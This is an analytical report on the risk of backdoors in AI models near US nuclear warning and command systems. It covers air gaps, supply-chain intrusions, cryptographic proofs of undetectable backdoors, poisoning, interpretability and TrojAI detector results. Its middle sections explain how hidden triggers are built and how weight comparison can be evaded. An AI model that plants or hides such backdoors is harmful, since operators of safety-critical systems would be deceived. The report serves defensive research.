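Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself between computers), damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz before security researchers identified it in 2010. The plant's control network had no internet connection, but the worm could travel on removable drives, and contractors probably carried it in unknowingly. Once inside, it looked for a particular arrangement of industrial controllers. When it found that arrangement, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings it had recorded earlier. Most analysts attribute Stuxnet to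 the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it.

The air gap at Natanz did not stop the Stuxnet worm, but it made the attack much harder. The attackers could not count on sending commands to the worm once it was inside, so they had to build every instruction into it, which required detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment. The worm also spread far beyond Natanz, which led to its discovery. Anyone trying to corrupt a nuclear warning model would have to prepare just as thoroughly, probably against a better-guarded target.

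Only a few states could mount an operation like Stuxnet, but the Pentagon does not assume that isolated networks are safe from less capable attackers. It sorts cyber attackers into four tiers of skill, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) lists access to "more isolated networks" among the abilities of the second-highest tier.

### Live systems and imported parts

Isolation is a good defence against attackers who have to reach a live system, as the makers of Stuxnet did. But an attacker who wants a backdoor in a model could instead tamper with a dataset, a software library or a set of weights before the operators bring it inside, and isolation is a poor defence against that.

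| What the attacker has to do | What isolation does |
|---|---|
| Log in to the live system from outside | Prevents it, if the separation is complete |
| Tamper with data, code or weights before delivery | Nothing, because the tampering happens elsewhere |
| Get the tampered item into the system | Little, because authorised staff bring it in, though they may inspect it first |
| Send commands, or learn whether the attack worked | Largely prevents it |
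| Activate the backdoor | Blocks a trigger that must come over an outside network, but not a date or something the sensors observe |

A model backdoor triggered by a date or a sensor pattern does not need contact with its makers, though ordinary malicious code, such as the XZ Utils backdoor, often does.

Isolation can still help indirectly if it leads a programme to import fewer files. Suppose that each imported file has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of containing tampering that inspection misses. If a programme imports 50 files a year for 20 years, the chance that at least one contains such tampering is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. At 5 files a year, the chance over the same period is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent. The 1 in 1,000 rate is invented, and most tampering would not affect a warning model because it would have been designed for another purpose. Even so, a strict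 limit on imports may protect a model more than the air gap itself does.

### What NC3 has to bring in

The protection that comes from age is running out as the Pentagon replaces analogue parts of NC3 with digital ones. Hays warns that the points where old and new equipment meet are more vulnerable to malicious software, false signals and attacks that overload a system. The ground system for the next generation of infrared warning satellites will also have to combine data from many networks. The NNSA expects new warheads, which may contain more information technology, to enter the stockpile after 2030.

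Old equipment could never have protected an AI component, because the component is new, digital and made largely of parts from outside. Programmers with security clearances can write a rule-based program from scratch, but a learned model usually depends on outside software and needs new data each time it is retrained. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* adds that commercial firms largely drive AI development, outside direct government control. The people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

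Contractors extend the problem to firms that the government does not supervise directly. The NNSA has seven main contractors, which rely on thousands of subcontractors, some of which supply weapon parts. The agency requires the main contractors to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity, but GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) found that three of the seven did not believe their contracts obliged them to. In May 2021 a ransomware attack hit one subcontractor, Sol Oriens. According to press reports that GAO cites, the attackers published invoices for NNSA contracts and descriptions of research projects. Sol Oriens said it had no indication that they had obtained classified information, but attackers can still learn from unclassified documents which companies supply what.

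Vetting lowers the risk from insiders but doesn't remove it. For nuclear orders, the military also requires several people to verify each critical step, according to Hays. It is not publicly known whether a similar rule covers the people who label training data or prepare model files for NC3.

NC3 also shares equipment with conventional forces. The United States has upgraded its early-warning radars with digital signal processing and connected them to missile defence. Hays writes that radars in Japan, South Korea and Israel can contribute useful data to the warning network, but warns that AI could spread errors between allies if an adversary has poisoned training data or can manipulate the data that allies share. An air gap around a nuclear command post would not prevent this, because the shared data are a legitimate input.

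### The intrusions at the nuclear weapons agency

Intruders have reached networks of the NNSA several times, including in 2020 and 2025.

The 2020 intrusion came through SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software many federal agencies used to manage their networks. GAO writes that the intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, had breached the company's networks as early as January 2019. They hid malicious code in Orion updates, which customers then installed themselves.

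In December 2020 Fortune (2020) reported that the hackers had targeted the Energy Department and its NNSA. Its unnamed source said the attack affected unclassified systems. In the Department of Energy's *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020), a spokeswoman said the malicious code was "isolated to business networks only" and had not affected the department's essential national security functions, including those of the NNSA. According to DW's *Cyberattack on US Department of Energy* (2020), she also denied an earlier Politico report that the attack had affected national security. The accounts are compatible if the code reached the NNSA's office computers and went no further. The department's finding was an early one, because it was still investigating.

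The July 2025 intrusion exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft said that three Chinese groups had exploited the flaws from as early as 7 July, according to Salem in *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*. The Energy Department's press secretary, Ben Dietderich, confirmed that the attack began affecting the department, including the NNSA, on 18 July, Cyber Daily reports. He told ProPublica that the department was "minimally impacted" and said that it knew of no sensitive or classified losses. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) cited an unnamed source who also said that no sensitive or classified information was known to have been compromised.

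A later press account placed the breach at the Kansas City National Security Campus, which makes about 80 per cent of the non-nuclear parts in the US stockpile. The account, excerpted in Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws*, relies partly on an unnamed source and does not establish whether the intruders were Chinese state hackers or Russian criminals. The intruders entered the plant's office systems. ExecutiveBiz's *Foreign Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws to Breach US Nuclear Weapons Plant* reports that outside specialists thought the plant's production systems were probably isolated.

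Isolation may have worked in both cases, since officials reported no damage beyond business or office systems. But nobody has shown that the intruders tried to get further and failed. The intrusions are also weak evidence of how well the command networks are defended, because the NNSA builds and maintains warheads, while the military runs most of NC3.

The malicious Orion code arrived in an update from a trusted supplier. An isolated network that installed the same update would also have imported the code, although the code could not have contacted its makers. In the SharePoint case, the department attributed the limited damage partly to its widespread use of Microsoft's cloud service. The flaws affected only servers that customers ran themselves, so in this case relying on an outside supplier was safer than running the software in-house.

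### What the auditors found

GAO's 2018 audit is the most detailed public evidence on whether US weapon systems are as isolated as their managers think. Between 2012 and 2017, testers routinely found serious weaknesses in systems under development. They took control of systems with fairly simple tools and mostly went unnoticed, partly because of poor password management and unencrypted communications. Programme officials still believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic.

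The audit also describes how weapon systems fall short of full isolation. Some share networks with logistics and personnel systems, or connect to contractors' networks. Others have no network connection but depend on equipment, such as electrical systems, that may be connected to the internet. Even air-gapped systems can be infected through USB devices and compact discs. Many weapon systems also contain commercial and open-source software, along with any weaknesses in it.

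These results cannot be applied directly to NC3. GAO withheld the names of the systems, warned that each example was specific to one of them, and noted that developers may have fixed the flaws before the equipment entered service. Its definition of a weapon system includes radios and satellites, so the sample may have included some NC3 equipment, but outsiders cannot tell. The most applicable finding is the officials' misplaced confidence, because people who wrongly believe their programme is isolated have less reason to check what it imports.

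The Defense Science Board was more pessimistic. It concluded in a 2013 report that the United States "cannot be confident" that critical computer systems would work under attack by a sophisticated opponent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. GAO quotes the same report as saying that "the adversary is in our networks". Both statements are about military networks in general. In a separate study more closely related to NC3, the board expressed "deep concerns" about the vulnerability of the President's command systems to cyberattack and electronic warfare, according to Inside Defense.

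In a later audit, in 2022, GAO found that the NNSA had fully adopted four of six basic practices for managing cyber risk in its ordinary computer systems, but none for the equipment in its factories. The NNSA accepted all of GAO's recommendations that year. A year later it estimated that it might have hundreds of thousands of factory systems, but it had no inventory of them, so it could not be sure that they were all isolated. It had asked each site to assess a single system or component as a learning exercise.

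### How much isolation can be relied on

Specialists outside the government tend to think isolation is becoming less effective. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, argues in *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021) that the United States has to update its nuclear technology, but that anything digital can be hacked and that using the same systems for nuclear and conventional operations adds to the danger. A 2018 report from Chatham House, a British think tank, judged attempted cyberattacks on nuclear weapons systems to be relatively likely and increasingly so. That judgement covers all attempts, most of which fail. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, says that AI interacts across nuclear systems instead of operating as a separate piece of hardware, which would make it hard to isolate. It wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out independent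 "fail-safe" reviews that take AI into account.

U.S. Strategic Command emphasises a different safeguard, keeping a human "in the loop". In the 2025 statement to Congress that Hays quotes, its commander promised to do this for all actions critical to informing and executing a President's decision on nuclear use. That promise does not cover tampering with the software that informs the human. The commander also said that the command would need "advanced platforms across multiple classifications" to make full use of AI, which suggests that AI work will span networks with different levels of secrecy. Moving data or models from a less protected network to a more protected one counts as importing them.

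Participants in the 2025 Federation of American Scientists workshop also proposed air gaps, but mainly to stop AI agents from spreading into other systems. They still considered the risk of data poisoning high. These views are consistent because an air gap can contain a program that is already inside but cannot undo earlier tampering with the training data.

The second premise is therefore doubtful if it means that attackers can break into a live NC3 network, but more plausible if it means they can reach something the network will later import. Even then, they would have to pick the right component and design a backdoor for a model they had probably never seen. Their chance of success depends largely on how NC3 programmes check the data and models they import, which the public sources do not describe.

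## Why opaque models hide tampering

If a tampered dataset or model file reaches an NC3 programme, engineers may still detect the tampering before the model enters service. The argument's fourth premise is that they won't, because the model is opaque. The Federation of American Scientists memo adds that "as models become more complex, they will be harder to debug". Whether either claim holds depends on what makes a model opaque.

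### Three meanings of opacity

A model may be opaque because its supplier withholds the weights or training data, or because a government classifies them. This secrecy no longer hinders engineers once they have the files. Secrecy also hampers attackers, but it keeps out people who might notice a backdoor, as an outside developer did with XZ Utils.

A model's complexity makes it hard to understand even when engineers have every weight, the numbers that determine its answers. An image classifier typically has millions of weights, and a large language model has billions. Each answer depends on many weights, which also affect the answers to many other inputs. Better analysis tools can reduce this kind of opacity.

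The lack of a specification is the hardest problem to fix. A specification states what the model should do for every possible input, and developers train a model because they cannot write that down. Suppose an engineer understands a missile-track classifier perfectly and finds that it gives low scores to tracks that flicker in a certain way. The engineer still could not tell from the weights whether an attacker planted the flicker as a trigger, the model learned the pattern from labelling mistakes, or harmless objects really do flicker that way.

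Arguments about "black box" AI often confuse these meanings. In the Anthropic dispute, giving the Pentagon all the model's weights would have ended the secrecy, but Pentagon engineers would still have struggled to interpret them or to decide what counts as a hidden bias.

### Reviewing code and reviewing weights

A reviewer of source code can ask why each line is there, because somebody wrote it for a purpose. Training finds a model's weights by automatic search, so nobody can state the purpose of any single weight.

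| | Source code | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer reads | Steps that a programmer wrote and usually named | Numbers that a training program adjusted |
| Where a function sits | Usually in one place | Across many weights that also serve other functions |
| What looks wrong | A step that the specification does not call for | Unclear, because there is no specification |
| What a new version changes | The lines that someone edited | Often nearly every number |
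| How to remove a fault | Delete or correct the lines | Retrain, or edit weights and risk side effects |

In a very small model, a backdoor would be as visible as a suspicious line of code. Imagine a classifier with three measurements, each between 0 and 1:

score = 0.6 × speed + 0.4 × altitude − 50 × max(0, flicker − 0.98)

The last term is zero until the flicker exceeds 0.98. At a flicker of 1 it subtracts a full point, which cancels even the highest score. An engineer who saw this term would want to know why it was there. But a deep network contains thousands or millions of such terms and feeds their results into further layers. Training without tampering also produces terms that stay at zero for most inputs, so a term that is rarely active is not suspicious in itself.

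Comparing two versions of a model reveals less than comparing two versions of a program. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that anyone can reorder a layer's internal units, along with the weights connected to them, without changing the model's answers. The two versions then differ almost everywhere, which obscures the few changes that matter. Reordering hid backdoors from the weight-comparison methods they tested.

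### Why testing misses a rare trigger

Engineers who cannot find a backdoor by reading the model can run it and look for errors. If the trigger appears in a share *p* of test inputs, the chance of meeting it at least once in *N* independent tests is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If a trigger appears in one input in a million, a tester needs about three million tests to have a 95 per cent chance of encountering it. With 10,000 tests, the chance is about 1 per cent.

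Even a tester who happens to use the trigger may not notice it. If the model gets 1 per cent of ordinary inputs wrong, three million tests will produce about 30,000 errors, and only about three of them will come from the trigger. The tester would have to investigate the errors one by one to find those three, and might still take them for ordinary mistakes.

The tester also needs to know the right answer for every input. Nobody has recordings of three million missile launches. A simulator could produce that many tracks, but if its designers did not know about the trigger and never included it, *p* is zero and no number of tests will reveal the backdoor.

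Testers could instead try every possible trigger, but there are usually too many. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible sequences of three tokens. At 1,000 prompts a second, trying them all would take about 32,000 years. A defender who has the model's weights can search faster by calculating which changes to a candidate trigger bring the model closer to misbehaving, and improving the candidate step by step.

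Some narrow models are small enough to test on every possible input. A classifier that uses four measurements, each rounded to 100 levels, has only 100 million possible inputs, and a computer that checks 1,000 a second would finish in little more than a day. Engineers would still not know the right answer for each input, but they could look for small, isolated regions where the classification suddenly changes. With ten measurements there are 10²⁰ possible inputs, and the same search would take about three billion years. Models that read raw images or radar signals use far more than ten measurements.

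### What cryptography proves

These calculations don't settle whether a cleverer test could find any backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that in some cases no practical test can detect the backdoor, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient program can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

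Their example is a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model's accuracy on a random sample of applications, so it learns little about how the model handles rare ones. A dishonest firm could build the model so that a small change to any application, such as to the last digits of the requested amount, secures approval. It could then sell the secret to applicants.

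#### A tester who can only ask questions

The first theorem concerns a tester who can run the model but not look inside it. The theorem relies on digital signatures, a standard method of proving who sent a message. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a signature, which anyone can check with a matching public key. Forging a signature without the secret key is infeasible.

The attacker adds a signature check to the model, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's answer. Otherwise the model works as before. A tester without the attacker's secret key cannot feasibly produce a valid signature, and so cannot feasibly find even one input on which the tampered model differs from the original. Seeing examples of triggered inputs does not help the tester make new ones.

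The method works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. The proof does not guarantee that the check stays hidden from someone who has the weights. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) say in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that such a person could easily discover it. They could not activate the backdoor, but knowing it exists is reason enough to reject the model.

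#### A tester who has the weights

The second theorem covers a tester who has all the weights and the training data, but it applies to much simpler networks. One of them classifies an input *x* by the sign of

*w*₁ cos(2π(*g*₁·*x* + *b*₁)) + … + *w*ₘ cos(2π(*g*ₘ·*x* + *b*ₘ))

The expression *g*₁·*x* means that the network multiplies each measurement by a number from the list *g*₁ and adds up the results. An honest developer draws the lists *g* and the offsets *b* at random, leaves them unchanged, and trains only the weights *w*.

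The attacker draws the lists *g* so that they look random, but for a secret key *k*, every *g*·*k* is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *k* to any input therefore moves every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(2π(*t* + ½)) = −cos(2π*t*), every term changes sign, so the sum does too and the model gives the opposite answer.

Detecting the pattern is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The theorem assumes that no efficient method exists for solving those problems. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for another simple type of network, which assumes instead that finding a hidden cluster in a random graph is hard.

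The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the customer's own data and tampers only with the random numbers. An audit of the data and the training program would therefore find nothing wrong unless it also covered the source of the random numbers. This backdoor is easier to copy than the one based on signatures, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

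### Why a real backdoor may still be detectable

The theorems prove that some backdoors are undetectable, but a particular backdoor may be detectable, depending partly on how the attacker planted it.

#### Backdoors planted by poisoning

Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoning the training data would probably leave detectable traces. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, has since proved a related limit. A poisoned model can respond to triggered inputs outside its training data only if it learns the rule that separates triggered inputs from others. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and learn the same rule. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, as a cryptographic rule should be.

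Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger was a high value at a single secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models separated triggered from ordinary inputs with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's with 85 to 93 per cent. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, and both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy, no better than chance.

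The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which defenders usually lack. Kaneko writes that in practice such examples come from deliberate attempts to break a model or from analysis after an incident, which may be too late for a missile-warning system. The result is still useful because it suggests that a supplier or insider who controls the weights or the random numbers might be able to plant a backdoor with cryptographic protection, while an outsider who can only add mislabelled examples could not.

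#### Backdoors in modern networks

The networks in the second theorem have a single hidden layer and are far simpler than most models in use. Three papers from 2026 try to close this gap.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a stronger result about detection for deep networks. The tampered and honest models are so alike statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. The result requires a fixed, random first layer that compresses the input, later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and inputs that are whole numbers within a limited range.

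The backdoor lets the attacker make a large change to an input while the model's output stays almost the same. This could cause errors in a sensitive system, but it is less useful to an attacker than being able to reverse the classification of any chosen input. Bogdanov and colleagues also report that someone without the key to the 2022 lattice-based backdoor can efficiently find ways to fool the model that are at least as powerful as those the key provides. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing out this weakness.

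The proof closest to a working sensor model is in Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. It applies to ordinary, already-trained image classifiers. The attacker adds a hidden pattern to some of the weights and covers it with random noise. Choudhary and colleagues proved that, under an assumption about how hard such patterns are to find, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one with only the noise added.

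Eggen and colleagues object that the proof compares the backdoored model with the wrong baseline, because honest training does not produce a model with added noise. Choudhary and colleagues had already answered this objection by arguing that nobody knows the distribution of honestly trained weights. They also proved that, under a condition on the original model, the noisy version gives every input the same classification as the original, so a sound detector would have to pass the noisy version as clean.

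The proof rules out a detector that judges every model correctly from its weights alone. A cautious buyer could still reject any model with unexplained noise, or compare the file with the original if it is available. The backdoor also lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a buyer who knew the original's score might notice. Eggen and colleagues avoid the noise by amplifying a pattern the network has already learned, but they only conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable.

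#### The limits of a mathematical guarantee

The proofs describe what happens as models grow without limit, so they do not establish that a backdoor in a network of a given size is undetectable. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built a small version of the 2022 backdoor that six statistical tests failed to reveal. But they warn that their networks, with at most 128 input values, may be too small for the underlying problem to be hard. The failure of six tests to find the backdoor is also much weaker evidence than a proof that covers every test.

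The guarantee covers only the model, not the records of its use. An attacker adds the same key each time they activate this backdoor, so a defender who keeps the inputs might spot the repeated change, as Collins and colleagues point out. This would help little if the attacker needed to use the backdoor only once.

The cryptographic triggers also require precise control of the input. An attacker who can edit a digital file has that control, but one who has to make a missile or decoy produce exact values in a distant radar probably does not. Goldwasser and colleagues do describe a version of the signature backdoor that tolerates some noise. No published experiment has sent a cryptographic trigger through a warning sensor.

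### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor they cannot detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The method comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gets 15 per cent of sums wrong, and an attacker may have chosen 7 + 5 as one of them. To avoid asking for 7 + 5 directly, the user picks a random number, say 30, and asks for 7 + 30, which is 37, and 5 − 30, which is 75 when only the last two digits count. The user then asks for 37 + 75 and gets 12, the right answer.

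The program received only random sums, not the one the attacker had corrupted. All three answers will be right about 61 per cent of the time, so the user can repeat the procedure with other random numbers and take the most common result.

This works because a known rule links the answer to one sum with the answers to others. Goldwasser and colleagues proved similar results for tasks whose true answers come close to a linear formula, a polynomial, or a function dominated by a few simple patterns, such as a short decision tree. The defender can query the model without needing its weights, but someone has to know that the task has such a structure. A classifier based on a few measurements might qualify, but nobody has shown that recognising a missile in raw infrared images does.

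The 2022 paper proposes a simpler defence, which adds random noise to each input and averages the model's answers. This protects against triggers that are small compared with the noise, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can corrupt the answers to a whole neighbourhood of similar inputs, so that the average is also wrong.

### What interpretability reveals about triggers

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model's internal numbers represent. The most detailed recent study of triggers is *LLM Forensics* (2026), by Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues at the French research institute Inria. It examines two versions of Gaperon, an English–French language model with harmless planted backdoors, at 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. When a trigger of three Latin-sounding words follows an English text, the models continue in French or German up to 99 per cent of the time.

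The researchers used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the model's internal values *x* as a sum of features:

*x* ≈ *b* + *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of internal values, and each *h* is its strength. Training keeps most strengths at zero, so only a few features are active at once. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a language.

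Antoun and colleagues looked for features that were active on prompts with the trigger but not on ordinary text or on plain requests for a translation. Without the translation requests, a feature that simply represents French would look like a trigger detector. To test whether the features controlled the behaviour, they then set them to zero on prompts with the trigger and added them to prompts without it.

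Detecting the trigger was much easier than controlling its effect. Some features in a middle layer of the larger model perfectly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. Some of these were in the layer's attention and feed-forward parts. Adding these features made the model switch to French on at most 2 per cent of clean prompts, and in one case removing them did not weaken the backdoor at all.

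The features useful for controlling the language switch were in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. Removing selected features there cut the rate of switching to French from 82 per cent to 3 per cent. Adding one of them made the model switch to French on 89 per cent of clean prompts. For German, removal cut the rate from 92 per cent to zero, but adding a feature did not produce any German. The researchers suggest that the models had seen too little German for a single feature to produce it.

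An auditor who finds a feature that responds to a trigger has good reason to be suspicious, but may not have found the part that needs repair. The backdoor could still work after the auditor deletes the feature and declares the model safe.

These results also depended on knowing the trigger. To approximate a blind audit, the team trained autoencoders on text without the trigger. Some features still distinguished prompts with the trigger fairly well, but the researchers needed such prompts to find these features. A real auditor would have to search tens of thousands of features without them. Some of the autoencoders also distorted the model so much that the backdoor hardly worked, so the team could not test whether removing features would disable it.

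The study used interpretability to examine a known backdoor in detail, but it does not show that interpretability can find an unknown one. The backdoor's behaviour was also unusually easy to measure. A backdoor that slightly changes a missile score might leave a less distinct trace, and the study did not cover models that read sensor data.

### Whether larger models are harder to check

The memo's claim about complexity is easiest to defend for language models, because they have more weights to examine and accept a far greater variety of inputs. Antoun and colleagues also tried a 24-billion-parameter Gaperon model, but their autoencoders did not train reliably, and computing costs limited further attempts.

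Below that size, their results do not show a simple decline. Detecting and controlling features were more clearly separated in the model with 8 billion parameters than in the one with 1 billion. The larger model also had features that responded to both the French and the German trigger in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare, while the smaller model had none. A larger model may have room to represent a trigger more distinctly, which would make the trigger easier to study, but two sizes from one model family are too few to establish a trend.

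The memo describes the AI already present in early-warning sensors as "simpler forms of AI". If this means rule-based programs, engineers can read the code, and the claim about opacity hardly applies. Narrow learned models are harder to check, even though they are smaller than language models. The strongest proofs that backdoors can be undetectable were first given for networks with a single hidden layer, and the one-pixel backdoors of 2017 were in small networks that read handwritten digits. A small model is easy to check only if it has few enough inputs to test completely, or if engineers know what it should do with each of them.

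A system's size is therefore a poor guide to whether tampering can go unnoticed. A small classifier that reads raw radar signals may be harder to check than a larger program whose developers can compare every output with a known rule.

### Whether tampering can spread unnoticed

According to the memo, opacity can let exploits "spread unnoticed", but the memo does not explain how. A backdoor in a set of weights spreads when people copy the weights or build new models from them, unlike the Stuxnet worm, which copied itself to other machines.

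A shared base model is the most plausible route. Training a large model from scratch is so expensive that many developers fine-tune an existing one, and only a few laboratories produce the most widely used ones. Choudhary and colleagues add that anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face for others to download. If several military offices adapted the same base model to summarise intelligence, translate messages and plan exercises, a backdoor in it could end up in all three tools. Fine-tuning might remove it from some and leave it in others. Each office would see a separate product with its own name and test results.

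Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base would not reveal such a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues studied such comparisons on a model with 4 billion parameters, and their best method usually pointed to the planted behaviour. But they assumed that the base was clean and the attacker had tampered with the fine-tuning. If the backdoor is already in the base, both models contain it, and the difference between them may show nothing unusual.

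Sharing also helps defenders, because more people examine a popular base model than a secret one, and if one of them finds tampering, everyone who uses the model can be warned. The warning helps only if each office knows which base its tools came from. Offices need records of this, because engineers may not be able to identify the base of a heavily modified model from its weights.

A backdoor is less likely to spread through a base model to the AI known to be near nuclear warning. A rule-based program has no base model, and neither does a track classifier that developers train from scratch on military recordings. Software that recognises objects in satellite images is more exposed, because its developers may well start from a public image model. The memo's claim is therefore plausible for language models and some image models, but it is not evidence that a backdoor could spread through the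 warning system as a whole.

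## What backdoor detectors find and miss

Engineers can still catch backdoors simpler than those proven undetectable, and researchers have built many detectors to do so. Most of these examine the finished model, because a buyer often cannot see the data or code that produced it.

| Approach | What the defender needs | What an alarm provides |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for a trigger | The model and some ordinary inputs | A candidate trigger that the defender can test |
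| Classifying weights | Many similar models already known to be clean or backdoored | A score, but no trigger |
| Reading activations | The running model and ordinary inputs | A warning about one particular input |
| Comparing with an earlier version | A trusted version of the same model | Words or inputs connected with whatever changed |

### Searching for a trigger

Training keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the weights. A search for a trigger, which specialists call trigger inversion, keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the inputs. To check whether a track classifier has a trigger that makes missiles look harmless, a defender could take a few hundred missile tracks that the model classifies correctly and look for one small change *δ* that flips them all:

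minimise over *δ*: average of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *w*), 0) over the tracks + *λ* × size of *δ*

Here 0 is the label for a harmless object, so the first part falls as the model mislabels more of the changed tracks as harmless. The second part penalises large changes, because a change big enough to make a missile's track look like an aircraft's would fool a sound model too. The defender chooses *λ* to balance the two.

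*Neural Cleanse*, an early method that Reese and colleagues describe, runs this search for every class in an image model and compares the results. If most classes require a change to half the image, but a patch in one corner makes the model label any image a speed-limit sign, the patch is probably a trigger. A track classifier with only two classes gives the defender little to compare, so they would probably also have to run the search on a clean model of the same design.

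According to Reese and colleagues, trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds of TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme on backdoors, especially as models grew larger. It needs a lot of computing power, and it finds only the kind of change it looks for, so a search for a small patch will miss a trigger that tints the whole image.

Text is harder to search than images because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed gradually, so the search has to choose among tens of thousands of separate tokens. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, such methods scored about 0.16 out of 1 for recovering triggers from one family of language models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that this was comparable to sampling sentences at random. Qin, Hua and colleagues made the problem easier by assuming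 that the defender already knows the planted behaviour, and searched for triggers based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They recovered triggers from toy models but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model until it can write out its own trigger.

### Classifying weights

A defender can also train an ordinary classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones. The defender collects models known to be clean or backdoored and reduces each to a list of features, typically the smallest, largest and average weight in each layer and the layer's singular values, which measure how strongly it amplifies different patterns in its input. The classifier then learns which features go with a backdoor. This method doesn't require running the suspect model, and one TrojAI team's software checked a whole set of malware-detection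 models in about ten minutes.

The result is a score that does not identify the trigger, so the defender cannot confirm it by experiment. Researchers usually summarise such scores by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

A detector with a high AUC can still miss many backdoors. Suppose the scores of clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width. If the defender sets the threshold so that the detector flags only 1 per cent of clean models, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 finds only about half of the backdoored ones.

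### The TrojAI tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran TrojAI's tests. For each round, the testers trained a new set of models and gave the research teams some of them, along with which ones had backdoors. NIST kept the rest secret and ran the teams' software on them, on virtual machines without a network connection, so that no one could solve the test by hand. Teams could resubmit roughly every 12 hours and so gradually tune their detectors to the secret models. NIST held back another set of models to check for this.

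The programme's final report gives AUC scores for several weight-based methods. The first method in the table uses simple statistics of the weights, and the second finds the weights that best separate clean from backdoored models.

| Models under test | Weight statistics | Selected weights | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2022 | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, 2022 | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
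| Object detection, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, first set | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, second set | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, 2023 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Malware detection, first set | 0.99 | – | – |
| Malware detection, second set | 0.99 | – | – |
| Malware detection, third set | 0.72 | – | – |

Most of these scores are high, but a detector's score on one set of models poorly predicted its score on the next. The method based on selected weights scored 0.96 on the 2022 object-detection models but 0.52, hardly better than guessing, on the 2023 ones. Another detector scored 0.93 on the same 2023 models, so their backdoors were detectable. One team thought the greater variety of triggers might have made its own method less accurate. Reese and colleagues also report that techniques developed for images often failed on language, and that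 adapting a detector to a new field took the teams significant work.

The malware detectors are probably the closest to a missile-track classifier, since some have only a few small layers. Backdoor detection using weight statistics was almost perfect on two sets of these models and much worse on the third. Results also varied by method. On models that detect malware in PDF files, three methods from one team scored 0.67, 0.80 and 0.91.

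How developers train a model also affects how well these methods work. Models fine-tuned from a common ancestor have similar weights, so an unusual change stands out. Models trained from random starting weights arrange their internal units in different orders. On digit-recognition networks trained this way, the method based on selected weights scored only 0.54, but sorting each layer's weights by size before comparing them raised the score to 0.87. Sorting made the results worse for models with a common ancestor, in one case lowering the score from 1.00 to 0.80.

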